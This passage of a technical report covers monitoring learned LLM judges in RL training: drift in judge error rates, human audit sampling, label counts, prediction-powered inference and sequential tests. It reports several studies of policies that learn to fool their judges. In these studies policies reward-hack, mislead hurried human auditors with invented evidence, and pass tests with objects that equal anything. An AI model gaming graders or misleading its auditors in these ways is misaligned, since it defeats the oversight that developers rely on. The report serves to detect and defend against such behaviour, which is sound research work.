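A live judge's TPR and FPR can also change when the judge itself is updated, unlike those of the fixed judges in these two studies. Li and colleagues measured the effect of updates alone by saving checkpoints of their critic before they froze it and having every checkpoint grade the same solutions, written by ten versions of the policy.

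| Critic's training step | AUC | Best threshold | Accepted solutions that were correct, at a threshold of 0.5215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.923 | 0.46 | 80% |
| 300 | 0.930 | 1.08 | 54% |
| 800 (later frozen) | 0.960 | 0.54 | 88% |
| 900 | 0.965 | 0.70 | 86% |

Between steps 200 and 300, the critic became slightly better at ranking solutions, but its scores shifted so much that far more wrong solutions passed the old threshold. The critic was being trained with an answer key at the time, so even updates based on true labels can make a fixed threshold unsafe.

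Developers should therefore log a live judge's TPR and FPR at the threshold in use and be ready to refit the threshold after an update. They should refit it on a separate set of labelled answers, as Collot and colleagues also advise, because a threshold fitted to the tracking set will look better on that set than on other answers.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* tracked a judge that was trained alongside its policy. When the judge's reward penalized accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones equally, its false-positive ratio stayed high. A heavier penalty for accepting wrong answers lowered the ratio to about 0.6. If this ratio is the false-positive rate, the judge still accepted about six in ten wrong answers.

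### Questions without known answers

All of this tracking requires questions with known answers, but developers often use learned judges because their training questions have no known answers. The judge may become less accurate only on those questions, in which case its tracked error rates don't change. The risk is greater when developers keep correcting the judge with an answer key, because the corrections cover the same kind of question as the tracking set.

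*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that the judge slightly underrated the policy on ordinary training problems but overrated it on hard ones. The hard set came from a separate run on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. There, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. Its AUC was 0.89. A developer who tracked the judge only on ordinary problems would have thought it cautious, but questions with no known answer are likely to be more like the hard set.

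Acceptance rates wouldn't have revealed the problem either. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted 65% of the correct answers to the hard problems and 9–10% of the wrong ones. At those rates, it would accept about 19% of all answers, close to the 17% that were actually correct, but around 40% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

The same judge was also less reliable on code than on mathematics. Before calibration, 87% of the mathematics answers it scored above 0.9 were correct, compared with 74% of the code answers. Refitting the two constants on 100 labelled code answers lowered its ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090, but this also required gold labels.

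Drift won't always be confined to questions without known answers. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, giving the judge the true answers to a few prompts helped keep the whole run stable, although all the questions were of one easy type. Developers can also choose a tracking set that covers hard questions and several subjects, and compare the judge's acceptance rate on it with the rate on questions without known answers. If acceptance rises only on the questions without known answers, the policy may have found a way to fool the judge, or it may have improved more on those questions. To find out which, someone has to check whether a sample of those answers is correct, and for legal advice or an essay that means asking people.

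## What do periodic human audits add, and how many labels do they need?

In a human audit, people check a sample of the policy's current answers, and the developer uses their labels to evaluate the judge, not to train it. An audit can catch errors that automated judges miss on tasks without an answer key. For example, the live judge, its frozen copy and an outside model may all approve a letter of legal advice because its argument reads well, but a person who looks up a case it cites may find that the case doesn't exist.

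### What people can notice

People can spot faults that nobody thought to measure. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, the training curves looked healthy, and only reading the responses revealed that the policy had learned to fool the gold judge. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service in which people review about 300 machine-written explanations each week. During a large online trial, the judge stayed within the range of human disagreement on every metric, but the reviewers still found rare problems and gaps in the judge's rubric that the numerical checks could not detect.

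Human reviewers can also find mistakes in stored labels. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers drawn from source documents. The stored labels recorded whether each answer repeated a planted false claim. If a judge flagged an answer that didn't repeat the claim, that counted as a false alarm. Human reviewers checked 25 of these cases and found no real false alarms. In 22 the answer contained some other error, in two the stored label was wrong, and one was unclear. A developer who trusted the stored labels would have tried to correct a judge that was right.

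Human labels are noisy, and how noisy depends on the task. In *PROBE* (2026), two annotators, both co-authors, checked whether software agents had broken written rules and disagreed on only one of 208 cases. On content moderation, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) reports that a majority vote of three people differs measurably from a single review. It therefore makes sense to have two people label part of every audit.

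*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes an arrangement that requires less reviewing. A person and the judge label each conversation independently, and only their disagreements go to a second reviewer, who sees both labels and the judge's reasoning. But when the person and the judge make the same mistake, the wrong label becomes final. Sending a random sample of the agreements to the second reviewer as well would show how often this happens.

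### Why the audit must include rejected answers

Auditing only the accepted answers, which are the ones that training reinforces, isn't enough to measure the policy's accuracy or the judge's TPR and FPR. Suppose the judge accepts 480 of 1,000 answers, and an audit finds that a quarter of the accepted ones are wrong. Then 360 of the accepted answers are correct, but the number of correct answers among the 520 rejected ones is unknown. If all 520 are wrong, the policy is 36% accurate and the judge's TPR is 100%. If half of them are correct, the policy is 62% accurate and the TPR is 58%. The FPR is also unknown, because it depends on how many wrong answers the judge rejected.

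The figures in *PROBE* show how much an audit of cleared cases alone can miss. Of the 207 cases where the annotators agreed, the judge cleared 48, and only four of those were real violations, so such an audit would have found the judge right 92% of the time. But the judge also flagged 159 cases, and 121 of them had broken no rule. It had cleared just 44 of the 165 cases without violations, a TPR of 27%. A policy trained on verdicts like these would often lose reward for work that broke no rule.

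### A sampling plan

A simple random sample of the policy's current answers gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's error rate, but most of the labels go to answers the judge got right. Developers can find more mistakes with the same number of labels by sampling some kinds of answer more heavily. The highest-scored answers are a good choice because they influence training the most. Answers on which the live judge and its frozen copy disagree are also a good choice.

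1. Take a batch of current answers and save the scores and verdicts of both judges.
2. Sort the batch into groups that don't overlap.
3. Draw answers at random within each group, accepted and rejected alike.
4. Have people label them without seeing any verdict or which checkpoint wrote them.
5. Weight each group's result by the group's share of the batch.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 answers and 400 labels.

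| Group | Answers in batch | Audited | Live judge's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live and frozen judges disagree | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Judges agree, 1,000 highest scores | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| All other answers | 8,000 | 200 | 10 |

The raw error rate is 70 out of 400, or 17.5%, which is far too high because the audit looked where mistakes were likely. The weighted estimate is

0.1 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

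The audit's estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, hardly better than the 1.5 points of a simple random sample of 400. The benefit of the extra sampling here is more examples of mistakes, since the audit found 70 and a random sample would contain about 40.

Every answer needs some chance of selection. If the developer left out the last group, the audit would miss 400 of the estimated 1,000 wrong verdicts, including ordinary-looking mistakes that fool both judges. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* uses a similar plan that samples from the explanations the judge passed, those it sent for revision and those it dropped, and gives extra weight to newer items, where drift is most likely.

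### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen accepted answers and find 30 wrong. The estimated error rate is 15%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval from about 11% to 21%. An audit of this size is large enough to distinguish a good judge from a terrible one, but too small to distinguish an error rate of 13% from one of 18%.

To compare two audits, the developer must choose how often to tolerate a false alarm and how often to catch a real change. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, each audit needs

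labels = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

or about 200. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Halving the change to be detected makes the audit more than three times as large, because a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 labels each time. At ten minutes per answer, 200 labels are about 33 hours of work and 680 are more than 110.

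These sample sizes apply to the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Detecting the same rise in the FPR takes about 200 *wrong* answers per audit. If the policy is right 80% of the time, that means labeling about 1,000 randomly sampled answers.

When an audit finds no errors, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at roughly 3 divided by the number of labels. With the 25 reviews in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, the true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as 12%. To lower the limit to 1%, people would have to check 300 answers and find no errors.

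### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

The judge has already graded thousands of answers that no person will read. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses those verdicts without trusting them. People label a random subset of the answers, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that subset from its acceptance rate on the rest:

accuracy estimate = acceptance rate on unlabelled answers − (judge's acceptance rate − human acceptance rate, both on audited answers)

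If the judge accepts 48% of 10,000 unlabelled answers, and accepts 50% of 200 audited answers where people accept 41%, its acceptance rate is 9 points too high on the audited set. Subtracting those 9 points from 48% gives an estimate that people would accept 39% of the answers. This estimate is unbiased, however bad the judge is, if the human labels are right and the audited answers are drawn at random from the same answers. A correction measured on last month's answers doesn't meet the second condition.

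Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate, which in this report's terms is

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*e* − *g*²)/*m*

Here *p* is the judge's acceptance rate, *e* is the share of its verdicts that are wrong, and *g* is the judge-truth gap. The judge alone grades *n* answers, and people label another *m*. PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ so that a poor judge counts for less. The older Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on the audited answers to solve the acceptance-rate identity for the accuracy.

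The table below applies their formulas to two judges from earlier examples, one healthy and one drifted. In both columns, the policy is 40% accurate and there are 200 human labels and 10,000 unlabelled answers.

| Standard error, in percentage points | Healthy judge (TPR 90%, FPR 20%) | Drifted judge (TPR 97.5%, FPR 85%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| PPI | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 2.5 | 3.4 |
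| Rogan–Gladen | 3.7 | 16.8 |

With the healthy judge, PPI++ makes 200 human labels as informative as about 370. With the drifted judge, they are only as informative as about 210, and plain PPI does worse than using the human labels alone. The savings therefore mostly disappear in the situation the audit is meant to detect, so a developer shouldn't collect fewer labels on the assumption that the judge will stay healthy. The Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unreliable with the drifted judge because it divides by the difference between the TPR and FPR, which is only 12.5 percentage points. Using verdicts from a frozen or outside judge that still separates right answers from wrong ones would save more labels.

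The average error is also worth testing separately. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes using a small labelled sample from each policy or time window to check whether a calibrated judge's average error is still zero. If it isn't, the developer refits the calibration or stops reporting accuracy from the judge. A stricter version repeats the check within ten bands, since overrated answers in one band can cancel underrated ones in another. The experiments used GPT-5 in place of human labellers, so they don't show how well the check works with noisy human labels.

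*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most PPI methods assume the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results. An audit that keeps choosing items based on the latest disagreements breaks this assumption, so it needs the selection weights described above or a newer method designed for adaptive sampling.

### Why repeated audits need a different test

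If a developer runs 20 independent tests during training, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the 5% among the tests, so that each has a 0.25% rate, keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, but each audit then needs about 370 labels instead of 200 to detect a rise from 10% to 20%.

A sequential test avoids fixing the number of looks in advance. Suppose an error rate of 10% among accepted answers is tolerable and 20% is not. Start with a score of 1. Each time an auditor finds a wrong answer among the randomly drawn accepted ones, multiply the score by 0.20/0.10 = 2. Each time the answer is right, multiply it by 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89. At a true error rate of 10%, the expected multiplier is

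0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 0.89 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow, and at lower error rates it tends to shrink. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the score *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can look after every label and raise an alarm at 20, and the overall false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%. If the true rate is 20%, the alarm takes roughly 75 labels on average. It needs fewer than the 200 above mainly because it compares the judge with a fixed limit, not with another noisy audit.

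Statisticians call this kind of running score an e-process. Li runs two at once, one on the product's incoming outputs and one on the fixed human-labelled items used to detect changes in the judge.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines sequential testing with model labels and human audits. Its guarantee depends on the audits being random, and the judges affect only how many human labels it needs. In tests with deliberately faulty judges, the method stayed valid and needed fewer human labels than its competitors, both when every judge's scores were too high and when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items. The gains were relatively larger with a target of 500 human labels than with 1,500. However, the guarantee assumes that the human labels are correct.

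### Can a policy learn to mislead its auditors?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. The two tasks were answering questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, with an argument for each answer, and writing programs. The rewards came from two learned reward models for the questions and from the two easiest unit tests for the programs. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether the output came from before or after training.

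| Reward used in training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models' correctness barely changed, but they argued more consistently for wrong answers, invented more persuasive evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read. Evaluators didn't put in less effort, since those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests.

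An auditor's FPR distorts an audit in the same way as a judge's. Suppose that 60 of 200 accepted answers are wrong both before and after training. If auditors accept 41% of wrong answers before training, they find about 35 of the 60 and report an error rate of about 18%. If they accept 65% after training, they find 21 and report 10.5%. The audit would show a clear improvement even though the true error rate stayed at 30%. Wen and colleagues make the same point about developers who spot-check a few outputs.

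Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training produces this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and found that the passages were cut so short in training that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could not check whether an answer was right. This left the policy almost no way to earn reward except by sounding persuasive.

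The critics then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model with a longer context, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the passages again, as in the original study, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and there was still no reward hacking. So the missing passages can't fully explain the original result.

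Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism is about how the models became persuasive, not whether people accepted more of the models' mistakes. The original result still seems relevant to audits of a live judge, because many judges in training loops can't check the truth either. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common on a shopping benchmark. Those figures describe ratings and wording, not how many wrong answers people accepted.

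The best reply to the objection is that the same study got its correct answers for the reading questions from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, so the result is mostly about hurried review. Auditors need the sources, enough time, and the means to run code or look up a citation. They could also write down their own answer before reading the policy's, as Zhou's commit-first judge did, though none of these studies tried that with people. A developer can estimate the auditors' own FPR by mixing in current answers whose correctness is already known. If that rate rises during training, the audit's results need correcting or the auditors need better tools.

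### Why old human labels go stale

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, a 2026 workshop paper by Laura Dietz on search and question-answering systems, argues that one careful set of human labels cannot validate a judge permanently. It describes a "co-adaptation spiral" that begins when researchers check a judge against human assessors, using outputs from the systems available at the time, and find good agreement. Builders then put similar judges inside their systems to rank documents or filter training data. Later human assessment confirms that this improves the systems. But the systems now share the judge's signal, so a high score partly reflects access to that signal, and the original check covered no systems of this kind.

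Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score regardless of its quality. The judge in this spiral need not change, so the term is broader here than in the rest of this report. The spiral also involves a whole field of systems over years, whereas a training run can move a policy away from its audited answers in a few hundred steps.

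She proposes collecting fresh human judgments of current systems in every evaluation cycle. Panels of judges, hidden labels and varied prompts don't suffice, because builders can add any of them to a system and optimize against it. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* makes the argument more plainly and says that human judgment is the only check that can't be built into a system this way. But the labels people produce can be built in. Once a developer trains a reward model on audit labels, the policy can exploit whatever the auditors tend to overlook, so human audits stay independent only if their labels are kept out of training.

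The paper argues a position and doesn't report an experiment, but the earlier results on judges and stored test sets support its main point. A developer can still use old labels to detect changes in the judge, as in Li's method, but also needs fresh labels to check whether the judge is right about the answers the policy writes now.

### When an audit set stops being held out

Suppose ten checkpoints are all 60% accurate, and a developer audits each on 200 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 65% on average, with the extra five points due to luck. Using the same questions for every checkpoint correlates the errors and shrinks this effect, but if later training choices respond to earlier results, the run gradually adapts to those questions.

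For this reason Chen and colleagues, in their review of self-improvement claims, count tasks as held out only if nobody has used them to select changes, checkpoints or settings. Of the 90 studies they coded that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% reported an evaluation on such tasks. Audit labels also stop being held out once the judge is retrained on them. The recommendation service described above adds its weekly labels to the pool for tuning the judge, so the resulting judge can be fairly measured on the next week's sample but not on those labels.

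Methods from adaptive data analysis make it safe to reuse a test set by limiting what each use reveals. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed the "reusable holdout", a test set that analysts can query repeatedly even when each query depends on earlier answers. Some versions use differential privacy, which adds enough noise to hide any single item's influence. The Ladder, a related method for competition leaderboards, releases a new score only when it is a significant improvement.

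Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the idea to systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Their method, REUSE, compares each proposed version with the current one on a fixed test set. The process that proposes changes learns only whether the new version was accepted, never its score. Later proposals can therefore depend on the test set only through a short record of acceptances and rejections. REUSE counts every record that could have occurred and divides one error budget among all of them. After *p* acceptances, a comparison in round *t* gets

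budget = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × *H* × *K*]

where α is the total risk of ever accepting a false improvement, *H* is the number of possible records with *p* acceptances, and *K* is the number of candidates per round. With α = 5%, one candidate per round and one earlier acceptance, the budget in round five is 0.05 / (30 × 6 × 4), or about 0.00007.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a forest-cover classification task, in which a language model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds. With 2,000 test items and 30 runs per method, keeping the best-scoring candidate led to 75 false promotions, about 19% of its promotions. The worst method had a rate of 20.7%. REUSE and a simpler correction that split the error budget evenly both made no false promotions, but REUSE improved the classifier by 7.02 points, compared with 2.35 for the simpler correction.

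Keeping the best-scoring candidate still produced a gain of 7.04 points, so the false promotions did little damage to the final system. The score on the reused test set overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. Studies of ImageNet and Kaggle likewise found less overfitting from test-set reuse than worst-case theory predicts. The guarantee matters more when a developer needs to trust each promotion.

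REUSE would be hard to apply to a human audit of ordinary size. Under the paper's formula and the budget above, if two versions differ on 20% of the items, the smallest improvement that a round-five comparison can reliably detect is about 14 points with 200 items, or 4.5 points with 2,000. The experiment also used automatic labels, which cost nothing to repeat. On open-ended tasks, people must label each new checkpoint's answers even when the questions stay the same, so reuse saves few labels. A developer with plenty of questions can draw new ones for each audit and keep a sealed set for the final checkpoint.

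## How early do these checks warn, and how should they be scheduled?

Warnings need to come early because a policy that has adapted to a bad judge may not recover under a better one, as in the iterated training that Wolf and colleagues studied. How often a developer needs to check therefore depends on how quickly co-adaptation develops.

These checks warn earlier than the reward curve, but that is an easy test because the reward usually keeps rising while a policy exploits its judge, and so never gives a warning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a model that earned separate rewards for behaviours such as searching and citing sources. It places the split between reward and held-out accuracy at step 1302, but its own timeline shows accuracy falling from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1000 while the training score rose. Regular accuracy checks could have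 caught this hundreds of steps sooner. A harder test is whether a check warns before true accuracy falls or exploits become common.

### How quickly policies fool a frozen judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang timed judge hacking in 42 training runs with 12 policy-judge pairs. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The eight judges were Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and their weights stayed fixed. Each judge was given a GSM8K problem and a solution, without a reference answer, and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a calibrated version of the judge's preference for "Yes" over "No". Runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, with 64 answers per step and no KL penalty.

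For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training, and then left it alone. The "fooled fraction" measures how much of the remaining room for false positives the policy has used up:

*h* = (FPR − FPR<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − FPR<sub>0</sub>)

where FPR<sub>0</sub> is the rate before training. If a judge starts by accepting 27% of wrong answers, *h* reaches 0.3 when it accepts 49%. Wang measured *h* over five-step windows and defined onset as the first step at which it was at least 0.3 in two windows in a row. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, with onset averaged over two to four runs.

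| Judge | Onset (step) | FPR, start → steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 13 | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 17 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3B | 19 | 45% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 8B | 23 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

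With the larger policy, onset came between steps 17 and 45. The wrong answers were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. The Qwen 7B judge accepted one in which every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

The FPR gave a much clearer early signal than accuracy. Under the Qwen 3B judge, the FPR rose by more than 20 percentage points in about 17 steps, while held-out accuracy fell by 8 points in 150 steps. Wang measured accuracy on 200 problems, which gives each measurement a standard error of about 3 points, so the decline would have been hard to recognise for some time.

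In 33 of the 42 runs, onset came before the ten steps in which the policy's training answers were most accurate, so an FPR alarm would usually have gone off while accuracy on the training problems was still improving. Wang concludes that onset doesn't mark the point where the reward stops helping. A developer who stopped every run at onset would have given up some measured gains.

But those gains were less valuable than they looked. In the four pairings with rising accuracy that Wang examined at step 50, the policy had mostly become more consistent at giving answers it already favoured. With the smaller policy and the Qwen 3B judge, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 13 points, while accuracy under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, rose by only 0.4 points.

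Wang also repeated the recipe with the answer key as the reward, using two seeds for each policy. After 150 steps, greedy accuracy had risen by 5.4 points for the larger policy (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) and by 2.2 points for the smaller one (−1.5 to 5.9). No pairing trained on a judge's verdicts gained more than 4 points on average at any evaluation. The judge's reward probably explains the larger policy's lack of progress, but the smaller one may have needed longer training.

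A more accurate judge may delay onset, although the evidence is weak. The correlation between a judge's starting AUC and its time to onset was 0.51, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.92. Size isn't a reliable guide either, since *h* levelled off at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, all judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one planned comparison, the pairing whose judge had the larger capability lead over its policy reached onset 2.6 times sooner, although one proposal predicts that a larger lead delays onset. Twelve pairings were too few to settle the matter.

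All of this evidence comes from one easy task, small models and one learning rate. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction, which is another reason to replicate the results.

### What carries over to a live judge

At step 0, a live judge is the same as a frozen one, so the policy can start exploiting its existing weaknesses just as quickly unless updates repair them first. The first few measurements therefore belong in the first 10 or 20 steps of any run. The fooled fraction is still useful as long as the developer measures it at the threshold currently in use, because updates can shift the judge's scores.

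The onset times in the table don't carry over to a live judge. An update might remove a weakness before the policy has exploited it, or create one that the starting judge didn't have. A live judge's FPR may not level off, and its starting AUC describes a model that training will soon replace. A rise in *h* could come from changes in the answers or in the judge, so the developer needs the frozen copy's verdicts to separate the two causes.

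In the closest matched comparison, Chen and Pan trained image generators with live and frozen judges. The judge's scores ended further from the outside panel's in every one of the five live-judge runs than in any of the five frozen-judge runs. This is evidence that a live judge can make the final result worse. It doesn't show whether the gap opens sooner with a live judge, because they compared only the final gaps.

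### Can anyone predict trouble before training?

Zhou proposes a risk score that a developer can calculate before the first update:

risk = FPR × (1 − accuracy)

This score is the share of starting answers that are wrong but accepted. For the earlier example, with 40% accuracy and an FPR of 20%, it is 0.12. Zhou reports that the score ranks settings by how badly they go wrong. It separates the extreme cases, because a policy that is already 84% accurate can't score above 0.16, and Zhou found only small gaps in such settings. But it does poorly on Zhou's own comparison of four sizes of Qwen3.

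| Policy size | Risk score | Final judge-truth gap | Least possible growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 4B | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 8B | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 14B | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The first and last columns of figures follow from Zhou's published rates. The starting gap can't be larger than the risk score, so subtracting the score from the final gap gives the minimum amount the gap grew. The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score and the largest guaranteed growth. This makes sense because a judge that already accepts most wrong answers has little room to get worse. The score also can't predict whether an individual run will inflate. Zhou's five Gemma runs began with nearly identical error rates, but only three inflated.

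The risk score does better in Wang's runs. Across the first eight pairings, its rank correlation was 0.88 with how high *h* eventually went and 0.74 with how early onset came, compared with 0.76 and 0.64 for the judge's AUC. Across all 12 pairings, the risk score's correlations drop to about 0.78 and 0.65, recalculated from the published figures.

The slope relating the judge's raw score to correctness did better on those eight pairings, with a correlation of 0.95 with the final level of *h*. Wang fixed this choice of predictor and its predictions before testing them on three new judges. The slope put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, whereas AUC got all three right. The slope's average error in predicting the final *h* was also about twice that of AUC (0.19 against 0.10). Wang calls the test inconclusive, since a random ordering of three judges would be correct one time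 in six.

*SimHack* (2026) reports that hacking can develop very differently from the same starting policy if the curriculum, the number of answers sampled or the learning rate changes. A policy that hardly ever hacks at first can still find an exploit and quickly start using it more often.

When hacking begins also depends heavily on the kind of flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B extra reward for one planted feature at a time. On the same instruction-following data, hacking began at step 116 when the feature was particular words and at step 478 when it was self-praise. Hacking tended to begin sooner when the feature was already correlated with good answers early in training. In two of the eight settings, hacking never appeared during the run.

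The researchers dated onset to when the gap between the biased and unbiased rewards was large enough and enough high-scoring answers had the feature. In one setting, different reasonable thresholds put onset between step 301 and step 443. A claimed lead of 40 or 50 steps can therefore depend heavily on the choice of thresholds.

### Asking the policy about exploits

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a warning in what the policy can explain, an ability they call PRIME after the paper's initials. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these tests but less than 10% of a complete set, which served as the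 gold standard.

At each checkpoint, the experimenters showed the policy a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass despite failing the task. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of hacks for which all three replies earned at least a 4.

The probe score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before the hack rate reached a sustained 25% near step 164. The probe also distinguished checkpoints that looked equally safe. The next table groups 200 checkpoints from before the sustained hacking and gives their hack rates 20 steps later.

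| Hack rate now | Low probe score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| In between | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

This is good evidence that the hack rate alone can miss a coming problem. But although the probe score gave an earlier warning than the hack rate, it crossed its threshold only after the policy's pass rate on the complete tests had peaked near step 100. That pass rate later fell to 12%, and a developer who tracked it might have had a warning about as early. Beigi and colleagues call 0.35 a descriptive threshold, so the lead time still needs testing on new runs.

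The probe may not work for learned judges, because it needs examples of the exploit and a policy that can identify what is wrong with them. If a policy miscalculates 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 and can't detect the error, it can't explain how that answer exploits the judge. Model size may also matter, since a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 0.10 on the probe, though it also rarely hacked.

The experiment's most useful lesson for scheduling is that a low exploit rate after a repair is no reason to check less often. Around step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking policy to the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its probe score stayed near 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, sustained hacking took 22 steps to return, compared with 164 to emerge the first time.

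### A schedule

The fastest onset in Wang's runs came at about step 13, so early readings need to be only a few steps apart. If an alarm requires two high readings in a row, it would sound for that onset at step 20 with readings every 5 steps, but not until step 100 with readings every 50.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Save a frozen copy of the judge, measure accuracy, TPR and FPR, and store a set of labelled wrong answers |
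| Every 5 steps until step 50, then every 10 | Measure accuracy, TPR and FPR on current answers, and re-score those answers with the frozen copy |
| Every 50 steps, and on any alarm | Cross-score saved policies and judges, and re-score the stored wrong answers |
| Every 100–200 steps, on a confirmed alarm, and before release | Have people audit a random sample of accepted and rejected answers |
| After any repair to the judge | Go back to measuring every 5 steps |

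The first intervals match the ones Wang used to measure held-out accuracy. The later ones are a judgement based on the memory needed to hold several models for cross-scoring and the days needed to collect human labels. A run with a lower learning rate or larger batches could use longer intervals. KL divergence can't reliably replace counting steps, because *h* reached 0.3 at 5.0–7.3 nats in one of Wang's pairings and at 13.5–15.8 in another. A short pilot run with gold labels would give a better idea of the pace.

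The stored wrong answers are needed because an improving policy stops producing some of the failures that a judge must be able to catch. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) warns that fresh answers then no longer show whether the judge can recognise those failures, and recommends auditing it on a reference set that preserves them. This set can reveal which failures the judge no longer catches, but current answers are still needed to find the new mistakes it accepts.

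A rising FPR needs a faster response than a falling TPR. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. A falling TPR means the judge is rejecting more good work, which wastes training, but the policy earns no reward for causing those rejections.

Developers can also collect outside scores when disagreement between the judges is high, as Chen and Pan did. They set their trigger relative to recent disagreement, so that it fired on a chosen share of steps. This makes the number of outside scores predictable, but the trigger fires just as often when nothing is wrong, so an alarm needs a fixed limit instead.

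Audits at intervals detect a change only after enough labels have accumulated. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulated using an evaluation score to decide which changes to a language-model product to release. At some point, the changes began to raise the score without helping users. With an audit rate of 0.4, a sequential test detected this in 96% of runs, typically 3.5 epochs after it began. A monitor that relied on the product's A/B tests detected it in only 1.7% of runs, probably because changes with very high scores skipped those tests. This is another reason for human audits to sample the answers a judge scores highest.

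### Reading the checks together

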